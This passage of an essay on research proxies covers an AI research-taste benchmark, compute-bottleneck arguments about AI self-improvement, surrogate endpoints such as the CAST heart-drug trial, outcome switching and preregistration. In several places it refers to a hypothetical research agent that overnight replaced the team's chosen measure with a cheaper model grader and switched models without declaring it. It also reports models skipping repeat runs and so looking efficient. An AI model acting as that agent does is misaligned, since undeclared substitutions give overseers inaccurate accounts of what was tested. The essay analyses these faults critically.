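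Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on one H100 and 120 hours of total time. The Researcher's thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. It can see its score on a validation set, but its final score comes from a separate test set of the same kind of data.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. To compare a model with the baseline, they take the lower of the two final scores and measure how much computation each side needed to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours to reach that score and the model took 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1, an older model, has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed only about 7% of the budget, or under three hours, to match what o1 achieved in 40.

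The best of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn put more trust in the trend. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months from 2023 until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

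The quality of the final result does not show the same acceleration. Judged only by their final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in the trend. The two findings are compatible if scores flatten out late in an attempt, because a slightly better method can then save many hours without changing the final score much. The first trend is good news for a team that wants to reach a known level of performance for less money, but the second is more relevant to a team that wants to get further than before on the same budget.

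The models' efficiency came mostly from using known ideas well. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the solutions the Researchers submitted. None contained a component new to the literature, and most of the efficient ones combined published methods. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Skipping repeats saves computation, so an agent can look efficient partly because it doesn't check whether its results are due to chance.

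### Can clever experiments replace computing power?

This view matters for forecasts of AI progress as well as research budgets. If AI systems take over AI research, the number of researchers could grow enormously while the number of processors grows slowly. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that AI could then improve its own algorithms faster and faster. This acceleration needs no new hardware, so it depends on whether better-chosen experiments can make up for scarce computing power.

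Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI research assistants probably can't replace costly experiments for long, because research needs both insight and experimental data, and neither fully replaces the other. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, so it borrows a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that value, it says, the acceleration in software progress would fade before software became ten times as efficient. It adds that experimental computing and software efficiency have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that progress depends on computing.

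Tom Davidson's reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), works out what the borrowed figure implies. It uses a standard economic formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour and α is the weight on computing, which Davidson sets to 0.5. The number ρ describes how easily labour replaces computing. If ρ is negative, the L term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which limits the pace to about 6 times today's. A ρ of −0.2 raises the limit to 32 times, and at a ρ of 0 there is no limit.

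Davidson thinks a limit of 6 is implausible. An unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, design them much better and stop them once they looked unpromising. A washing-machine factory has no comparable options. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same processors could run more experiments. Davidson therefore places ρ between −0.2 and 0.

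Davidson argues that the world can run fewer experiments close in size to the largest models than it could ten years ago, because those models have grown faster than the supply of processors, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is Davidson's reply to the objection that only experiments of that size count. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that software progress could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year on existing hardware.

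A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that the formula also works in the other direction. In a world with extremely slow processors, someone could have used it to argue that vastly faster ones would speed up AI progress only about fourfold. The commenter also notes that the computing power available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude over the previous 13 years, while research labour had varied by only three or four.

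In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) answers Davidson by asking which discoveries small experiments can make. By combining three well-known improvements that work at any scale, Josephson's team cut the computation needed to train a 165-million-parameter model 3.5-fold. Josephson puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind modern language models, at 10- to 50-fold, but only at large scale. A researcher limited to small runs might have rejected it. Josephson accepts that mid-sized experiments may be enough to spot such ideas, but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use hundreds of H100s. The team tested only one model size, so the large-scale figures come from other people's work.

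Neither side had TasteVal in 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn have since put their estimate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. This raises the estimated chance that improvements in taste alone could set off an accelerating loop from 51% to 88%, and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these numbers naive extrapolations because they are based on the assumption that taste improves as fast in research at the largest scales as it does on one H100. That assumption matches Davidson's position on the point that Josephson disputes, and TasteVal can't test it because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that one processor can handle.

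### Choosing what to measure

The main objection to this view is that it has been tested on tasks that specify the score in advance. They set which number Guo and colleagues' agent has to improve and which number the world models have to predict. In TasteVal, the validation score predicts the final mark very well, so if a small trial misleads the Researcher, the next validation score will usually reveal the mistake. The invented agent had no such check when it let a model grade the answers and estimated the feature's effect without switching the feature off. An agent could do very well on TasteVal and still make both choices.

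Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this objection. For four tasks, they withheld the validation data and the scoring function, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the score while they worked.

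In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and those scores often predicted the hidden ones poorly. The newer model seems to have chosen better proxies, which is some evidence that this skill improves too. But the models only had to guess a score that someone else had chosen.

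*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes tactical taste (how to climb a mountain) from strategic taste (which mountain to climb). TasteVal covers only tactical taste. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist and finds that the newest models design better studies but mostly fail to pick better questions.

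In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, where there is no score to consult. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, about two standard errors above guessing, while the estimated agreement among people was 77%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Hall and Myers. It compares proposals that models wrote from the 2025 literature with what researchers published in 2026, and finds that the models match the broad directions but do far worse on concrete approaches. However, a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

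People who favor cheaper experiments can reply that people usually choose the research question, so an agent only needs good judgment about how to investigate it. That holds as long as the agent keeps to the measure it was given. In the invented example, the team chose to measure false answers as judged by people, and the agent replaced that measure overnight with a cheaper one.

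## The view that a proxy must be validated first

The overnight agent let a model grade the answers, so its conclusion depended on the assumption that a change that lowers the grader's count of false answers would also lower the count made by people. In the 1980s, heart doctors similarly assumed that reducing irregular heartbeats would also reduce deaths. This was plausible and had statistical support, but a large trial showed that it was wrong.

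Medical researchers have long seen surrogate endpoints fail, and many statisticians in the field hold that a proxy needs validation before anyone draws conclusions from it. On this view, a blood test can't stand in for survival until researchers have measured both and found that the test predicts survival.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and its electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, and half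 of those deaths were sudden, presumably from a disturbed rhythm. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, adds that patients with more frequent extra beats had a higher risk of dying, regardless of how well their hearts pumped.

Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms, and by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them. Doctors also prescribed them widely for harmless-looking extra beats. A portable heart monitor could quickly show whether the beats had stopped, but nobody had shown that patients who took the drugs lived longer.

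The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research body, set out to measure the drugs' effect on deaths. Its pilot study of 500 patients showed that doctors could recruit suitable people and adjust their doses, but it was too small to reveal an effect on mortality. The full trial started in June 1987 at 27 centres. Each patient first took the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats subsided went on to the comparison. The trial then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient compared, which should have given the drugs their best chance of showing a benefit.

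In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial, which included 1,498 patients in the final count.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed rhythm | 43 | 16 |
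| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, against 3.5% on placebo, and most of the additional deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, angina and non-fatal rhythm problems were about as common in both groups, so a trial that measured only side effects in survivors would have missed the harm. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the additional deaths.

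A third drug, moricizine, showed no significant excess of deaths in 1989 and stayed in the trial. The investigators stopped testing it early too, in August 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both stages, explains that they stopped because too many patients had died of heart causes in their first two weeks on the drug, and because it had little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

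### How a surrogate can improve while patients get worse

Patients with more extra beats did die more often. But Fleming and DeMets, two statisticians who reviewed failures of this kind in 1996, wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", meaning that a measure that correlates with an outcome does not necessarily work as a substitute for it.

A hypothetical drug shows why a proxy must be validated first. Suppose 60% of untreated patients have a rhythm disturbance. Within a year, 10% of patients with the disturbance die, as do 5% of those without it, so overall mortality is 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 5% = 8%. The drug cuts the share of patients with the disturbance to 20%. If it has no other effect, mortality should fall by a quarter, to 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 5% = 6%. But the drug also harms the heart in a way unrelated to the disturbance, which adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk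 of death. Mortality therefore rises by a quarter, from 8% to 10%.

| | Deaths with the disturbance | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Drug, as predicted from the surrogate | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Drug, with the direct harm | 14% | 9% | 10% |

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In both the treated and untreated groups, patients with the disturbance are 5 percentage points more likely to die than those without it, so checking the correlation within either group would not reveal the harm. It shows up only when treated patients are compared with untreated patients who have the same surrogate result. Among patients with the disturbance, 14% of the treated die, compared with 10% of the untreated. Among those without it, the rates are 9% and 5%.

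Even with a bigger effect on the surrogate, this drug would have done more harm than good. The drug removes the disturbance from 40% of patients, and each removal lowers the risk of death by 5 points, so the benefit is 0.40 × 5 = 2 points. Abolishing the disturbance entirely would raise the benefit to only 3 points, less than the 4 points of harm. The calculation also depends on the disturbance causing the deaths. If scarred heart tissue causes both the disturbance and the deaths, removing the disturbance prevents no deaths, and mortality rises to 12%.

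The harm is also much harder to detect than the benefit. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial with about 27 patients in each group has a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the disturbance from 60% to 20%. Detecting a rise in deaths from 8% to 10% just as reliably takes about 4,300 patients in each group. Surrogates are attractive because they allow much smaller trials, but trials that small can easily miss a rise in deaths, so a harmful drug can look good for years.

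Surrogates have also misled researchers about treatments other than the heart drugs. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a trial in which 202 women past menopause took either sodium fluoride or a placebo. Fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35%, but the women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. Surrogates can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. In a trial of 1,441 people with diabetes, tiny deformities in the blood vessels of the eye at first made tight control of blood sugar seem harmful, but longer follow-up showed that it clearly reduced visual impairment. Even an agent that used the early measurement only to rule out bad treatments would have rejected this one.

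### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the standard criterion for when a measurement can stand in for an outcome. A variable is a surrogate for the true outcome if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the variable is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. By this criterion, the surrogate only has to be good enough to detect an effect on the outcome, not to measure its size.

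The definition is hard to check directly, so statisticians work with four criteria derived from it. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, and f(T | Z) for the distribution of outcomes given the treatment. In the notation of Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, the criteria are:

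1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T). The surrogate carries information about the outcome.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). For patients with the same surrogate result, it makes no difference to the outcome which treatment they had.

The invented drug meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth, because a patient with the disturbance has a 14% risk of death on the drug and a 10% risk without it. Correlation satisfies only the third criterion. Prentice gives tumour shrinkage as an example of how the fourth can fail. A cancer treatment toxic enough to kill patients also affects survival through its toxicity, so shrinkage doesn't account for its whole effect.

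The same test applies to the overnight agent's grader. The treatment is switching the feature off, the surrogate is the grader's verdict, and the outcome is the verdict of human checkers. Suppose the grader tends to mark heavily hedged answers true even when they are false, and switching the feature off makes the model hedge more. People would then find more false answers among those the grader marks true with the feature off than with it on. The grader would fail the fourth criterion even if it agreed with people on 90% of the unmodified model's answers. Researchers commonly check a grader against people on ordinary output, which tests the third criterion but not the fourth.

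Later work found serious problems with using these criteria in practice. The second requires proof that the treatment changes the true outcome, and Buyse and colleagues note the objection that a team with such proof no longer needs a surrogate. The fourth requires that a difference be absent, which a significance test can't establish, so a trial too small to detect the direct harm would seem to confirm that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect.

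In 1992 Freedman and colleagues proposed instead to estimate how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. If β is the effect on the outcome and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is 1 − βₛ/β. It should be 1, or 100%, for a perfect surrogate. But for the invented drug, the overall effect is +2 points and the adjusted effect is +4, so the proportion is −100%. In real data on ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues got 134%. In *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (2002), Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues construct a case in which the surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly but the proportion can take any positive value.

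### Checking across many trials

Buyse and colleagues' own method is designed for a doctor or regulator who wants to predict the size of a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. One trial isn't enough for this, because it supplies only one pair of effects. Their method therefore uses many trials, or many hospitals within a few trials, and has two steps.

In the first step, researchers estimate two numbers for each trial i, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the true outcome, βᵢ. In the second, they ask how well the α values predict the β values. In the simplest version the answer is

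R²(trial) = d_αβ² / (d_αα × d_ββ)

where d_αα and d_ββ are the variances of the two effects across trials and d_αβ is their covariance. An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate fixes the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 means that it is no help. A second figure, the individual-level R², measures whether patients with better surrogate results also have better outcomes. Ten drugs that suppress a rhythm disturbance, each with a different direct harm, could give a respectable individual-level figure and a poor trial-level one.

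For ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues tested whether the time until the disease progressed could serve as a surrogate for survival. They used four trials with 1,194 patients, divided into 50 units, most of them single hospitals. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89, so they accepted the surrogate. For an eye disease that gradually destroys vision, they tested whether the change in eyesight after six months could stand in for the change after a year. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48, and they rejected the surrogate even though it was the same measurement taken six months earlier. Stopping a training run early to rank the candidates relies on the same kind of proxy.

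Even 0.94 leaves much uncertainty about any one trial. In a smaller ovarian cancer trial with 274 patients, the treatment lengthened the time to progression by about 28%. From this, the method predicted that survival would be about 19% longer, and the actual figure was about 15%. The prediction was close, but its standard error was large enough to allow anything from 8% shorter survival to 53% longer. The surrogate also saved limited time, because most patients died within a year of progression. A measurement taken shortly before the outcome is easier to validate, but it avoids little of the wait.

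### HIV and job training

Some surrogates have been validated. In HIV, researchers first tried counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, but these didn't account for the whole effect of treatment. Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, did much better. In the 1990s scientists pooled drug trials with more than 5,000 patients and found that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load went with a lower risk of disease progression, across several classes of drugs. The FDA approves HIV drugs based on viral load, according to POZ, a magazine about HIV.

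Biology helps explain the difference. HIV drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, and the virus causes the disease, so most of the benefit has to come from lowering the viral load, which doctors measure. But viral load doesn't reflect a drug's toxicity, so doctors have to watch for that separately.

Economists have the same problem with slow outcomes such as lifetime earnings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term results into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They first learn to make this prediction from a dataset that records both the short-term results and the long-term outcome. They then make it for everyone in an experiment whose long-term outcome isn't known yet. The difference between the treated and untreated groups' average predictions is their estimate of the long-term effect.

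This works under three assumptions. The experiment must assign treatment at random, or as good as random. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term results, which is Prentice's fourth criterion again. And the relation between short-term and long-term results must be the same in both datasets. Using several measurements makes the second assumption easier to satisfy, because an effect that bypasses one of them may show up in another.

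Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of employment records. Data from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's average effect on employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. So a good proxy can be more precise than the target measurement, as well as faster. But they could check the estimate only because someone had collected data for the full nine years.

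### What happened to cancer drugs approved on surrogates

The FDA's accelerated approval programme provides the largest record of what happens when people act on a surrogate before validating it. Since 1992 the agency has approved some drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate it considers "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". In cancer, the surrogate is often tumour shrinkage or the time before the disease gets worse. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

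*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed up 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%) and had not for 19, while 7 still had no results. Among the 39 with results, a promising surrogate led to a demonstrated benefit about half the time.

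The other half may still have helped patients. In slower cancers, patients often go on to other treatments that blur a difference in survival, as Edward Cliff points out in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). We also can't work out a likelihood ratio for the surrogate without knowing how many drugs with poor surrogate results would have helped patients. The 43% measures how often drugs approved this way went on to show a benefit, and it depends partly on which drugs companies chose to test.

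*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. It found a survival benefit for 27 and none for 30, and the effect of the other 33 was unknown. But it also estimates that early access gave American patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, about 76,000 additional years of life by 2022. Three approvals account for 68% of those years. Anyone who wants to require full validation before approval has to consider the patients who would have gone without those three drugs.

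The promise of a later check offers less protection than it seems to. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of the 48 approvals the FDA converted from accelerated to regular status relied on surrogate measures again. The confirmatory step often repeated the substitution it was meant to check, much as a research agent might check one automatic grader against another. Mistakes also take a long time to correct. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) counts 31 American cancer approvals that had been withdrawn by August 2025. The 23 that began with a trial without a control group took five years on average to be withdrawn. One of those 23 was withdrawn even though tumours had shrunk in 66% of patients.

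### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

Applying this standard to AI research means asking what a benchmark score stands in for. Psychologists face a similar problem because they cannot measure intelligence or anxiety directly, as they can height. They say a test has construct validity if its scores support claims about the quality it is supposed to measure.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for evidence of this in 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts read the papers. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and even an argument that the design reflected users' needs could count. About 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages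 are approximate because the experts' judgements were not very consistent. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

One of their examples of a benchmark that looks sound but can mislead is AIME, a mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model would handle larger numbers, which such models struggle with. The exam was a reasonable test for the students it was written for, and the problem arose when people reused it for something else.

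*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) seeks a way to measure the problem. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and their scores should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The usual statistical model treats each score as partly a shared ability and partly noise specific to that benchmark.

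These checks are useful, but they fall far short of what Buyse and colleagues ask for. They show that scores are correlated across existing models, as extra heartbeats and deaths were across patients. A research agent usually needs to know whether a *change* that raises the score also improves the ability. Suppose an agent trains a model on thousands of questions written in the style of the benchmarks. All the scores could rise without the model getting better at any other mathematics. To find out whether a benchmark can be used to judge such changes, researchers would have to make many different ones, measure how each affects both the score and performance on the real task, and test how well the effect on the score predicts the effect on the task.

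*Language Models as AI Research World Models* comes close to this design. It compares the gains a language model predicted with the gains measured in many real experiments, so its proxy, the model's forecast, has the right kind of validation record. But the experiments measured a score, and the record doesn't extend to whatever that score stands for.

### What validation costs and how far it reaches

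The obvious objection is that validating a proxy costs as much as the experiments it is supposed to replace, because someone has to run the target experiment many times to learn whether the proxy predicts it. A team with a single question and one night to answer it would do better to spend its money on answering the question directly.

This is right for a single use, so the case for validation depends on using the proxy again. Suppose the team with the $10,000 target experiment spends $230,000 validating its small-model proxy on twenty claims, with one target experiment and three $500 proxy runs for each. Testing a later claim with three proxy runs alone saves $8,500, so the validation pays for itself after 28 uses. If the team had already run the twenty target experiments for other reasons, it would need only $30,000 for the proxy runs, which it would recover after four uses. A laboratory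 can therefore validate a proxy for a fraction of the full price by keeping its old results and rerunning the cheap version of each experiment.

Twenty cases may not be enough, however. Suppose ten of the claims are true and ten are false, and both experiments measure their own model without error. A loosely linked small model shows the effect for 30% of false claims, and a closely linked one for 5%. The loosely linked model would show the effect for at most one of the ten false claims about 15% of the time, and the team could then easily mistake it for the closely linked one. With twenty false claims, it would show the effect for at most one less than 1% of the time.

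A proxy is easiest to validate when the true measurement takes little effort per item. Bean and colleagues used a language model to screen 2,189 articles for their review, after comparing its judgements with human ones on a sample of 50. People then read the 522 articles it let through and kept 445. The model could still have wrongly excluded some relevant papers, but they didn't base any conclusion about a benchmark on its judgement alone.

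The harder problem is that a proxy validated for some treatments may not work for others. Prentice defines a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. DeMets warns that even within a class of drugs, a surrogate's success with one drug doesn't guarantee success with the next. Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, did improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. Someone who had validated the suppression of extra beats as a proxy using only beta blockers might have approved encainide with confidence.

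Evidence that a proxy fails is also limited to the setting where it was tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom nobody had direct evidence. On this argument, researchers should retest a failed proxy in a new setting before rejecting it there.

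There is no formula for deciding how similar trials must be before they can be pooled to validate a surrogate. Molenberghs and colleagues see little difficulty in pooling trials of the same or closely related treatments, and advise more care when the trials are more loosely related. Buyse and colleagues add that variety is an advantage if the relation between surrogate and outcome holds across the trials, because a surrogate that predicts well across different patients and treatments is more likely to predict well in the next trial. So a team that validates its proxy on varied cases can use it more widely if it passes, but is also more likely to find that it fails.

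Research agents make this limit more pressing. An agent that switches off one feature after another in the same model, with the same grader, is like a researcher testing drugs from a single class, and an earlier validation may well cover its next experiment. But if an agent invents a new kind of change every night, each change can affect the outcome in a way that the earlier validation didn't test, such as by making the model hedge. An unvalidated proxy could still help the agent decide what to try next, since even DeMets, who wants researchers to rely on surrogates as little as possible, accepts them for finding doses and for early signs that a drug is active.

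## The view that undeclared changes and easy tests are the real fault

An agent that uses an unvalidated proxy can still report something true and useful if it claims only what it tested. In the worked example, a positive run was much stronger evidence about the small model than about the large one. An agent that reports the finding for the small model, and says that it switched models, therefore has fairly good evidence for its claim.

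Some people therefore look for the fault in procedure. They object to agents that change an experiment without saying so. Separately, they object to tests that a false claim would probably pass, even if the agent followed its plan exactly.

### Outcome switching and the COMPare project

The complaint about undeclared changes comes from clinical trials. Before a trial starts, its investigators list the outcomes they will measure and choose one or two primary outcomes to judge the treatment by. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes without telling the reader. Investigators who planned to count deaths after a year, and found no difference, could report hospital visits after six months instead, and readers would mistake a lucky result for the planned one.

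Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial they used a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, the entry in a public registry. Three people checked every comparison, and each trial took between one and seven hours to check. If a paper declared that an outcome had changed, they counted that outcome as correctly reported.

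The investigators had planned 97 primary outcomes and 818 secondary ones. Their papers left out 19 of the primary outcomes and 367 of the secondary ones, and added 365 unplanned outcomes without saying they were new. Authors declared only about 14% of their additions. Nine of the 67 trials had nothing to correct.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the other 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal* said it lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although its papers included 63 undeclared new ones. It also said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification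 "is not an altar at which to worship", since plans can turn out to be wrong.

Plans can be wrong, but in their letters Goldacre and colleagues asked authors only to declare their changes. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes at the end of their own study and disclosed this in their paper.

A companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), includes a better answer from a team that had tested drugs for high blood pressure. The team replied that it had listed all its outcomes before unblinding the data, when no one could yet see which patients had taken which drug. Outcomes chosen at that point can't have been picked because they gave a favourable result. Goldacre and colleagues respond that the reporting rules still require authors to declare any change made after the trial starts, and that this trial had several conflicting lists of planned outcomes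 in different places. Readers therefore had no way of knowing which list the team meant to follow.

The project did not try to judge how often switching changed a trial's conclusion. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found eight studies that had looked at statistical significance. In those, switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see everything the investigators had measured.

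### Preregistration and legitimate changes

Preregistration extends the idea of a trial registry to other kinds of research. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers who preregister a study settle its design and analysis, post the plan publicly before they see any outcomes, and then report every analysis they planned. The overnight agent could have done this by describing the target experiment in a time-stamped file and specifying how large a fall in false answers would count as a reduction.

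A plan of this kind can be changed. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reporting randomised trials, lists slow recruitment, funding problems and new findings from other studies as examples of circumstances that researchers may not foresee. It asks authors to report what they changed, when and why. The timing matters because a change made after unblinding carries a different risk of bias from one made before.

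The same distinction applies to the agent. Suppose it discovers that the large model doesn't fit in memory, switches to the small one before seeing any results, and records the change. It now has weaker evidence about the large model, but the results didn't influence its choice. Suppose instead that it marks 50 answers with one grader, sees no improvement, and tries a second grader. The reader then needs the first grader's result as well as a note that the grader changed.

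Sometimes a change makes the test better. Lakens's *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that departing from a plan can make a test harder to pass as well as easier, and is sometimes the right response to a mistake in the plan or a failed assumption. For example, if an agent finds that its grader passes every hedged answer, it should replace the grader.

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, argues that this flexibility defeats the purpose of preregistration. A procedure's error rate is how often it would go wrong if repeated many times. If the plan lets researchers react to their data, each repetition might bring different departures from it, and nobody can say how many there would be or what effect they would have. Rubin concludes that we learn no more about the error rate from such a plan than from having no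 plan.

The argument works against anyone who wants an exact error rate. It has less force against using a plan only to let readers notice that the agent intended to study one model and studied another. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes a different objection, that statistical inference can be valid without preregistration. That objection is also compatible with using a plan this way.

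Even if the assistant fully declares the swap, the team's question about the large model remains unanswered, and the team must still decide whether to run the target experiment.

### Severity

Following a plan doesn't make a test hard, either. The agent could have preregistered the small model, the 50 prompts and a lenient grader, followed that plan exactly, and still got a result it would usually have got even if the claim were false.

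The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed the idea of severity to describe what such a test lacks. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must fit the hypothesis, and the test must have had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. That probability is the severity with which the hypothesis has passed the test.

In Mayo's example, someone takes 100 measurements to find out whether a body of water is warmer than 150 degrees Fahrenheit on average. The mean is 152, with a standard error of 1. If the true average were 150 or less, about 98% or more of such samples would have given a lower mean, so the claim that the water is warmer than 150 degrees passes with a severity of about 0.98. With the same measurements, severity is lower for stronger claims. It is 0.84 for the claim that the water is warmer than 151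 degrees, and only 0.16 for the claim that it is warmer than 153.

In the running example, a false claim would have failed the $10,000 target experiment 95% of the time, but a single run of the weaker-link proxy only 69% of the time. The narrower statement about the small model, if false, would have failed that same run 90% of the time. Repeating the proxy many times and taking the majority result would still let a false claim pass about 30% of the time, because the small model shows the effect that often when the large one doesn't.

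A test can be severe and still have a low likelihood ratio. For example, an experiment might come out positive 6% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. It fails 95% of false claims, as the target experiment does, but a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. That result also meets one version of the agreement condition that Mayo cites, which requires only that the data be more probable if the hypothesis is true. A reader should therefore also ask how often a true claim would pass, which statisticians call the power of the test.

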